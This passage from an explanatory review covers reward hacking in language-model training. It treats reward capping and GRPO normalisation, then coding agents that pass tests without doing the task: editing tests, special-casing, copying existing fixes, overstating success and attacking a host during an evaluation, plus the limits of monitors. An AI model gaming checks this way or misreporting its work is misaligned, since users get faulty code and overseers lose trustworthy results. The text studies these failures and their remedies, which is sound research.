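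PAR held its win rate during a second pass through the data, while the model trained on rescaled scores got worse. PAR rewards above about 0.8 also no longer tracked the judge's assessments well, which supports limiting the gain from very high scores. But part of the benefit may simply come from a relatively stronger KL penalty, because PAR shrinks the reward to a range of 1 and leaves the penalty at its old size. Raising the penalty tenfold also reduced reward hacking. The best version of the model in each run was only slightly better with PAR, so its main advantage is that it gives a developer more time to stop training before quality falls.

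### Rare, enormous errors

Whether a KL penalty protects the language model also depends on how large the proxy's errors can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential function. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, even though their answers are on average no better than the starting model's.

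For example, suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. If the language model produces such answers 1% of the time, its average score rises by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead produces answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average also rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. The model needs fewer high-scoring answers when their scores are more extreme, and the penalty for their rarity grows too slowly to offset this. If the chance of a score above t were e^−t, both strategies would have a divergence of about 10.

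A cap removes this opportunity. If scores are limited to between 0 and 5, a policy with a divergence of 0.0003 can raise its average score by no more than about 0.06. The cap has to apply to each answer. Kwa and colleagues show that capping the average score instead makes things worse. The model then gains little from a higher average, so it does best by reducing its divergence to almost nothing, which a few extreme answers make possible.

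They found little sign of the problem in the reward models they tested. They used one of these models, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 passages written by a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for sequences of words with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more extreme scores may exist.

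The quality losses that Gao and colleagues measured therefore probably have another cause. Kwa and colleagues prove that light-tailed errors do no lasting harm if they are independent of an answer's true value, but they suspect that real errors aren't independent. Answers with large errors may tend to be bad, as rambling answers are when the reward model favours length. A cap helps against such errors only if they produce unusually high scores.

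### A ceiling without a floor

Kwa and colleagues also warn that capping rewards can do harm when extreme outcomes are real. If a trading program's rewards have fixed limits, it isn't trained to treat a huge gain or loss differently from one that just reaches the limit. For a language model, the corresponding case is a rare answer that causes serious harm.

Suppose a developer adds a penalty of 1,000 for dangerous medical advice. A cautious answer scores the same as the reference answer, and a specific one scores 2 points more unless it is dangerous. For each reward, the table shows the calculated probability of danger above which the cautious answer becomes the better choice.

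| Reward | Specific answer, safe | Cautious answer | Dangerous answer | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2 | 0 | −1,000 | 0.2% |
| Ceiling at 1, no floor | 1 | 0 | −1,000 | 0.1% |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid | −0.13 | −0.69 | −1,000 | 0.06% |
| PAR | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 | 43% |

A ceiling alone makes the language model more careful, because it limits the reward for taking a risk and leaves the penalty unchanged. PAR also has a floor, which removes nearly all of the penalty. Defending against an unreliable proxy requires only the ceiling, so a developer could apply PAR to the reward model's score and then subtract the penalty for harm.

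The logarithm of the sigmoid has an upper bound but no lower bound. In the experiment, it avoided the collapse that the raw score caused, but Fu and colleagues list it among the methods that let the score rise while quality fell. Their experiment included no severe penalties, so it doesn't show how well any of these rewards would prevent rare harm. Large penalties also bring back the unstable training that bounded rewards are meant to avoid.

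### A penalty that cancels out

Many developers now use a training method that limits penalties even if the reward itself has no floor. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the dominant method that, unlike PPO, needs no critic to predict returns, according to Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The language model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

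A = (r − mean)/std,

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's rewards.

Suppose G − 1 answers earn the same reward R and one catastrophic answer earns R − P. The mean is then R − P/G. The catastrophic answer lies P(G−1)/G below the mean, and each of the others lies P/G above it. The variance is

(1/G)·[(P(G−1)/G)² + (G−1)·(P/G)²] = P²(G−1)/G²,

so the standard deviation is P√(G−1)/G. Dividing by it gives

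A = −√(G−1)

for the catastrophic answer and 1/√(G−1) for each of the others. The penalty P has disappeared.

| Penalty, with G = 8 | Reward minus the mean | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.00875 | −2.65 |
| 10 | −8.75 | −2.65 |
| 10,000 | −8,750 | −2.65 |

(Some programs compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which changes −2.65 to −2.47.) No combination of rewards can give an advantage below −√(G−1), because the advantages in a group add up to 0 and their squares add up to G. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

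*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* shows in Proposition 2 that Pop-Art's normalised targets have a maximum size of √((1−β)/β), which equals GRPO's limit of √(G−1) when β is 1/G. But Pop-Art converts its predictions back to the original reward scale, so a large penalty stays in proportion to the other rewards. GRPO uses its normalised advantages directly in the update.

### Useful answers and rare harm

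The division changes how a language model weighs usefulness against harm. In the earlier medical example, a specific answer earns a reward of 1 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, while a cautious answer earns 0. A specific answer therefore has a higher expected reward than a cautious one only if the probability that it is dangerous is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

While the language model is still mostly cautious, a group of eight answers might contain only one specific answer. Its advantage is +2.65 if it is safe and −2.65 if it is dangerous, so on average GRPO makes specific answers more frequent whenever the risk is below 50%. The delivery robot had the same limit when its rewards were clipped to −1 and 1. GRPO's limit falls as specific answers become more common, to about 26% when they make up half of all answers and about 22% when they make up nearly all. Raising the penalty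 from 1,000 to a million would barely change these figures.

In a group that contains a catastrophe, the large penalty instead shrinks the differences between the other answers. If half of eight answers earn 1 and the other half earn 0, their advantages differ by 2. If one of the answers worth 0 earns −1,000 instead, the difference between the useful answers and the remaining zeros shrinks to 0.003. From that group, the language model learns to avoid the catastrophe but learns almost nothing about usefulness. The full difference returns in the next group without a catastrophe, so if catastrophes are rare, the model still learns nearly as much about usefulness overall.

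These figures are calculations, and none of the experiments below varies the size of a large penalty for a rare harm. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested the same cancellation with small rewards. His agents did household chores in a text-based simulation and earned a reward of 10 for success. They also earned a small reward, multiplied by 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, whenever they got better at predicting their next observation. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 respectively, with no trend over the tenfold range. In every case, the agents settled into situations that were easy to predict and ended up succeeding in no more than 1% of tasks.

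The small reward became so powerful because early in training every attempt in a group often failed. The main reward was then the same for all of them, and the division blew up whatever differences remained. When Wang removed only the division, the agents succeeded about as often as agents without the prediction reward. This is good evidence that the division cancels the size of a reward, though it comes from one researcher's preprint. (His groups pooled up to 200 single steps, which is why the advantages could exceed the limit for a group of eight.)

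GRPO's limit on advantages also doesn't protect against an unreliable reward model. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores turns even the smallest lead by the highest-scoring answer into a full-sized advantage. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B with GRPO on raw scores, its win rate fell from about 68% to 52% while its score kept rising. With PAR, the win rate fell only to about 62%.

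"Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF" attributes PAR's smaller benefit under GRPO to the lack of a critic that it could stabilise. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards may be another reason. If two answers score 5 and 6 points above the reference, PAR gives them 0.993 and 0.998, which should leave little incentive to prefer the second. But in a group of two, GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of −1 and +1, as it would the raw scores. A hard ceiling below 5 would make the rewards equal, so both advantages would be 0. Nobody appears to have compared gradual ceilings like PAR's with hard ones under GRPO.

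### Dropping the division

Dr. GRPO, a variant that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. In the medical example, the only specific answer in its group has an advantage of 0.875 if it is safe and −875 if it is dangerous. The highest acceptable risk returns to 0.1%, as the developer intended. But an advantage of −875 can destabilize training, and if the developer clips gradients to prevent that, the penalty loses some of its effect again.

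If every reward is either 0 or 1, dropping the division makes rare failures count for less. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that a lone failure among eight answers then has an advantage nearly three times smaller. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the general pattern. For a prompt on which the language model succeeds with probability p, Dr. GRPO in effect maximises p, while GRPO with large groups maximises 2·arcsin(√p). The slope of that function is

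1/√(p(1−p)),

which is about 10 at a success rate of 99% and 2 at a rate of 50%. GRPO therefore values an improvement from 99% to 99.1% about five times as much as one from 50% to 50.1%. If a developer scores harmful answers 0 and harmless ones 1, the division directs more effort towards prompts where harm is rare. It weakens a penalty only when the developer has made that penalty much larger than the other rewards.

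The choice may matter little for ordinary tasks. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 52.6% with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs that dropped both the division and an adjustment for answer length. The difference between the methods is about as large as the difference between those two runs, and training lasted only 80 steps.

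### Normalising harm separately

A developer can also keep the division but apply it to usefulness and harm separately. Girgis and colleagues compare two ways of combining a reward with a cost. One subtracts the weighted cost from the weighted reward and normalises the result. The other normalises each part first and combines the two advantages:

A = λ_R·(R − mean R)/std(R) − λ_C·(C − mean C)/std(C).

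With the first method, a cost's effective weight is λ_C times std(C), divided by the standard deviation of the combined signal. It therefore changes from group to group, and raising the weight of one cost also changes the balance between all the other parts. Girgis and colleagues mention an existing system that adds up scores for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety with equal weights before applying GRPO. In such a system, safety has little influence in any group whose answers differ mainly in politeness.

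With the second method, the weights keep their meaning. Suppose one specific answer in a group of eight has a usefulness of 1, the cautious ones have 0, and C is 1 for a dangerous answer and 0 otherwise. The specific answer's advantage is 2.65·λ_R if it is safe and 2.65·(λ_R − λ_C) if it is dangerous. On average, training favours it when the risk is below λ_R/λ_C, so a developer can set a limit of 0.1% by making λ_C a thousand times λ_R. Normalisation still removes the severity of the harm, because costs of 1 and 1,000 come out the same. To treat a fatal error as worse than a rude remark, a developer has to give each its own cost and weight.

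Girgis and colleagues set limits on how often each kind of violation may occur and used a Lagrangian method to derive the weights from those limits. In a small grid world, they allowed stepping on lava and running low on battery at a rate of 1% each. They report that normalising the parts separately kept agents closer to the limits than normalising the sum, with equal or better performance, in the grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

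Violations in those tasks are common enough for the algorithm to count. If only one answer in a million is dangerous, hardly any group will contain one, so neither the normalised cost nor its weight will respond. Developers would have to produce such cases deliberately, for instance by training on prompts that tend to provoke them.

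## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

For programming tasks, developers can often do without a reward model. They run the agent's code against automated tests and give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. Wang and colleagues point out that this reward depends only on the result, not on how the agent arrived at it. Many people nevertheless assume that it is hard to exploit because a program does the checking.

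### What a passing test suite leaves open

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) explains how the team builds such tasks to train its language models. Each task starts from a past change to a real software project. The team separates the fix from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its earlier state. The agent then reads a description of the problem and writes its own fix. The tests have to fail on the old code and pass on the original fix, but this does not show that they would fail on a wrong fix.

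Tests can also reject a correct solution. The Qwen Team found some that expect a spelling mistake from the original code, which no agent could guess from the description. Passing the tests is therefore a proxy for solving the problem, and it leaves three kinds of loophole:

- **Special-casing the tests.** The agent writes code that gives the expected results for the tested cases without solving the general problem.
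- **Altering the scorer.** The agent changes the tests, or the program that runs them, so that faulty code passes.
- **Reading the answer.** The agent finds the original fix or the expected results and copies them.

A copied fix usually works, so a user might be happy with it. But rewarding it trains the agent to search instead of program, and counting it in test scores overstates what the agent can do. Capping the reward doesn't help with any of the three, because the cheat gets the same reward of 1 as an honest solution.

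Agents have the most to gain from cheating on hard tasks. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1 and a shortcut passes them 70% of the time. Taking the shortcut lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.25 on a task it solves honestly 95% of the time, but raises it by 0.60 on a task it solves honestly only 10% of the time. An agent trained on these rewards should learn to cheat mainly on tasks it has trouble solving honestly.

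### METR's tests of o3

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes cheating by models from more than one developer, but most of its examples come from OpenAI's o3. In HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in more than 30%, and on one task it eventually cheated in every run. METR's main explanation is that o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. Another possible reason is that RE-Bench tasks are harder.

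The true rates could be higher. METR looked for suspiciously high scores in RE-Bench and had another language model flag suspicious runs in HCAST, then checked the results by hand. When it tried both methods on an older model's runs, each missed cases that the other found.

METR also tested whether instructions would stop o3. It added different requests to one optimisation task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

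| Added request | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

With 20 runs per row, these differences amount to two or three runs and could easily be chance. None of the requests clearly helped.

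Ignorance of what the user wanted doesn't explain the cheating either. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans to cheat fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR contrasts this with the CoastRunners agent, which had no concept of what people meant by a race. METR knows of only one case of a human tester cheating in this way, though testers could earn more money by scoring higher.

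A model receives no reward during an evaluation, so cheating there isn't direct evidence that a reward caused it. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training environments similar to the tests. This is plausible, but METR also considers that a model may treat some tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

### Tests that only a cheat can pass

It is often unclear whether a run counts as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. The researchers altered the tests in existing tasks to contradict the description. If a function should return 4, for example, the altered test might require 5. In a second version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass breaks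 the instructions. For tasks based on real software projects, they discarded any altered version that the original fix or the unchanged code could still pass.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the software-project tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests, and o3 passed about 49%. Cheating was much rarer on short, self-contained programming problems; GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one altered value.

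The version with contradictory tests gives stronger evidence of cheating, because no interpretation of the task can justify passing tests that contradict each other. When a single test disagrees with the description, an agent might think that the test is right and the description is out of date, even though its instructions said otherwise. Neither version shows how often agents cheat in normal work, because every task forces the agent to choose between cheating and failing.

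On the contradictory software tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, which accounted for more than 79% of their cheating. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods, including special-casing. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Other comparisons that Rogero collects also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that they did, except in the GPT family, while on a benchmark called SpecBench, they cheated less. Both results are possible, because a more capable agent can find more shortcuts but needs them on fewer tasks.

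### Searching for an answer that isn't there

Several audits in 2026 examined coding agents that looked up existing answers. Rogero reports that Cursor had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. METR found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

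Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether agents look for an existing fix when there is none to find. He gave eight models from five developers 20 hard tasks from three large software projects and ran each model three times per task. The agents had no internet access, and the project history ended at the starting point. Nearly every model still looked for the fix. Many searched the project's history first, then its internal storage, then the rest of the file system. On two of the tasks, which asked for a corrected email address and a missing file-type label, no model searched. This fits the idea that agents look for shortcuts when they are stuck.

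Gui believes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. His experiment doesn't test that explanation, since he didn't train any models or know what these ones had been trained on. Some of the searches may also have been innocent. The agents could read files but not edit them, so searching was one of the few things they could do. Gui's account of the instructions mentions no rule against using an existing fix, and a programmer who found such a fix would normally be right to use it.

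Gui also ran Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. It looked outside the project on only one task, where inspecting the installed software was a normal part of the job. He concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but Cursor's 63% for the same model makes this doubtful. Cursor used a public benchmark, while Gui used private tasks and his own set of tools, and either difference could have changed the model's behavior.

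In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they did so mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and that the agents who first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents in training, so we can't tell from it whether a reward had taught the agents to do this.

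### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can also make it hard to say how capable a model is. METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same tools. The result depends on how one counts those runs:

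| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The first row uses METR's standard method, which probably understates what the model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it. In the last row, the model gets credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

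METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Evidence from training

Data from training runs can show whether cheating helps a model pass the tests. The Qwen Team reviewed training runs of its Qwen-Turbo model after removing later changes from the project histories and blocking internet access for tasks that didn't need it. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred and how often runs with that behaviour passed the tests.

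| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the test program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Writing the fix with the scorer in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
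| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |

Only runs that retrieved an existing solution passed much more often than average. The Qwen Team takes the lower pass rates for the first five behaviours as a sign that its precautions had reduced the advantage of these shortcuts. That may be true, but agents probably try shortcuts more often on tasks they can't solve, which would lower the pass rates even if the shortcuts helped. Finding out whether a shortcut helps would require comparing runs on the same task.

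The team then got better evidence that the reward encourages cheating by training Qwen-Turbo with and without a penalty for detected shortcuts. Without the penalty, the share of passing runs could keep rising while more of them relied on shortcuts, and late in training the share of runs that passed without shortcuts fell sharply. This didn't happen with the penalty. Because the two training runs differed in whether shortcuts earned the full reward, comparing them supports a claim about what causes the cheating, which evaluating a finished model can't do.

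*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's account of training the model of that name, reports a similar problem in which agents repeatedly obtained published fixes and built their own solutions from them.

Rogero reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, examined how o3 responds when a person's instructions conflict with what the grader rewards. They found that o3 increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed. Rogero also recounts that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months before the company noticed, and argues that continued training reinforced this behaviour. Training would have reinforced it only if the exploits helped the models earn reward.

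*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a more controlled design with two scorers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters train for 500 steps on a reward from a scorer with known loopholes, while a strict scorer checks the same programs without affecting the reward. If the first scorer passes 80% of the programs and the strict one passes only 50%, at least 30% of the programs passed because of a fault in the first scorer. A growing gap would show that training was increasing the exploitation. The models learn about the loopholes beforehand, from their instructions or from documents in earlier training, so the design can show whether a reward strengthens a known trick but not how easily an agent would discover one.

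### Cheating in everyday use

People who use coding assistants have seen similar behaviour. Zhong and colleagues mention a developer whose assistant deleted a test file instead of fixing the fault. Transluce, a research organisation, searched a collection of real coding sessions for agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Rogero reports that both behaviours were common and that nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases.

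*EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial agents and found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Google's Gemini CLI also misbehaved, but didn't explicitly hack the reward. The tests used benchmark tasks, so they show that these products can misbehave, but not how often users encounter this behavior.

Customers encounter the problem in everyday use, but their sessions provide little evidence of its cause, because the agent earns no reward during a session and its training combined many rewards. An agent might exaggerate its success because test-based training rewarded results that merely looked finished, or because human raters preferred confident answers.

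### Penalties for detected cheating

One remedy is to subtract reward when an agent cheats. In the Qwen Team's experiment, a monitor checked the commands, files and network connections in each run and penalised the parts that matched a list of suspicious patterns. After each stage of training, a language model reviewed new runs and the team added any recurring tricks to the list.

The table gives results on three versions of SWE-bench. The columns for all passes count both honest passes and those the monitor flagged.

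| Benchmark | All passes, no penalty | All passes, with penalty | Honest passes, no penalty | Honest passes, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 50.4% | 33.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 61.1% | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The average share of runs that the monitor flagged fell from 37.8% to 1.3%. The model without the penalty passed more tests on every benchmark, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen it.

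Honest passes may have risen simply because the model now attempts the tasks on which it used to cheat, not because the penalty made it a better programmer. Without the penalty, about 65% of the runs that the monitor didn't flag passed the tests. If the model had stopped cheating and solved the tasks it used to cheat on at the same rate, it would have reached about 65% honest passes overall, which is more than the 60.5% it did reach.

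The same monitor applied the penalty and counted the cheating, so the 1.3% excludes any cheating it didn't detect. METR warns that penalising detected cheating can teach a model to hide it.

How large a penalty has to be depends on how reliable the monitor is. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability p, a shortcut passes with probability s, and the monitor catches the shortcut with probability d. If every detected shortcut loses P, the shortcut has the higher expected reward as long as

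P < (s − p)/d.

With p at 10%, s at 70% and a monitor that catches 90% of shortcuts, a penalty of about 0.67 removes the shortcut's advantage. If the monitor catches only half of them, the penalty has to be 1.2.

The second case may be closer to current practice for complex software. Zhong and colleagues found that language models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on software-project tasks. Raising the penalty to make up for missed cheating would also punish honest runs more harshly when they are wrongly flagged, and it may have little effect under GRPO, which divides out the size of a penalty.

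### Changes to instructions, tests and environments

The other remedies make cheating less attractive or less feasible without relying on a monitor. Zhong and colleagues measured several of them on the contradictory version of their tasks:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
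| Stricter instructions | Software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | Software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | Software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of up to ten | Software projects | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

The large effect on o3 seems to contradict METR's finding that instructions barely changed its behaviour. One difference is that METR only told o3 what not to do, while the strictest instructions in ImpossibleBench also gave it an alternative, which was to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests. The results for the option to call a person also suggest that an alternative helps. But that option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, and an agent trained only on passing tests would get no reward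 for using it. To preserve this behaviour through training, developers would have to reward justified refusals.

Figures for newer models are also mixed. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests, an instruction against hacking reduced cheating on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20.0% for Claude Mythos Preview and from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But on impossible tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, cheating by Opus 4.6 rose from 24.0% to 31.6% with the instruction.

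Developers can also restrict access to the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, cheating almost never succeeded, partly because an agent is unlikely to pass an absurd test it has never seen. But the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks. Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but it couldn't stop agents from special-casing the test inputs.

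*EvilGenie* found that checking the finished code with held-back tests did very little to improve the detection of cheating, while a language model that reviewed the code was highly effective in clear cases. Held-back tests also can't expose a copied fix, because the copied code is correct.

Removing the answers from the environment addresses that problem more directly. Gui cites Cursor's finding that scores fell substantially when it sealed off the project history and the web. But agents may keep searching after the answers are gone, as they did in his own experiment. He also cites audits in which cutting off the internet didn't end the behaviour, but instructions that named the forbidden sources reduced it. If developers remove the answers before training starts, searching for them takes time and earns no reward, so agents should have less reason to learn the habit.

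Environments are hard to clean thoroughly. *MiMo-V2.6* points out that building a project with the correct fix in place can leave traces of the solution. Xiaomi's team therefore cleaned its environments, had them deliberately attacked before use, and continued to audit them during training. The attacks uncovered many ways to cheat that the cleaning had missed and that the team had never seen in training. The team also added examples based on early cases of cheating to an earlier stage of the model's training. METR similarly recommends using monitors to find and fix faults in the scorer instead of punishing the model.

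Developers can also remove tasks that an honest agent can't pass. A test that requires an unguessable spelling mistake is an accidental version of ImpossibleBench, and in training it rewards only agents that cheat. The Qwen Team built a language-model judge to find tasks with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests. These flawed tasks were much more common among the tasks that the team's model never solved. Training on the filtered set improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro and left results on Verified about the same. The team didn't report whether the filter also reduced cheating, although it removes some of the tasks on which cheating has the greatest advantage.

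Tests can't judge how a web page looks, so the Qwen Team compared different ways of scoring pages. When a language model judged the code and still images of the page, agents learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. The team then had a program click through each page as a user would and based the score on recordings of what happened. Agents trained on this score did better on new tasks, and their code stayed about the same length.
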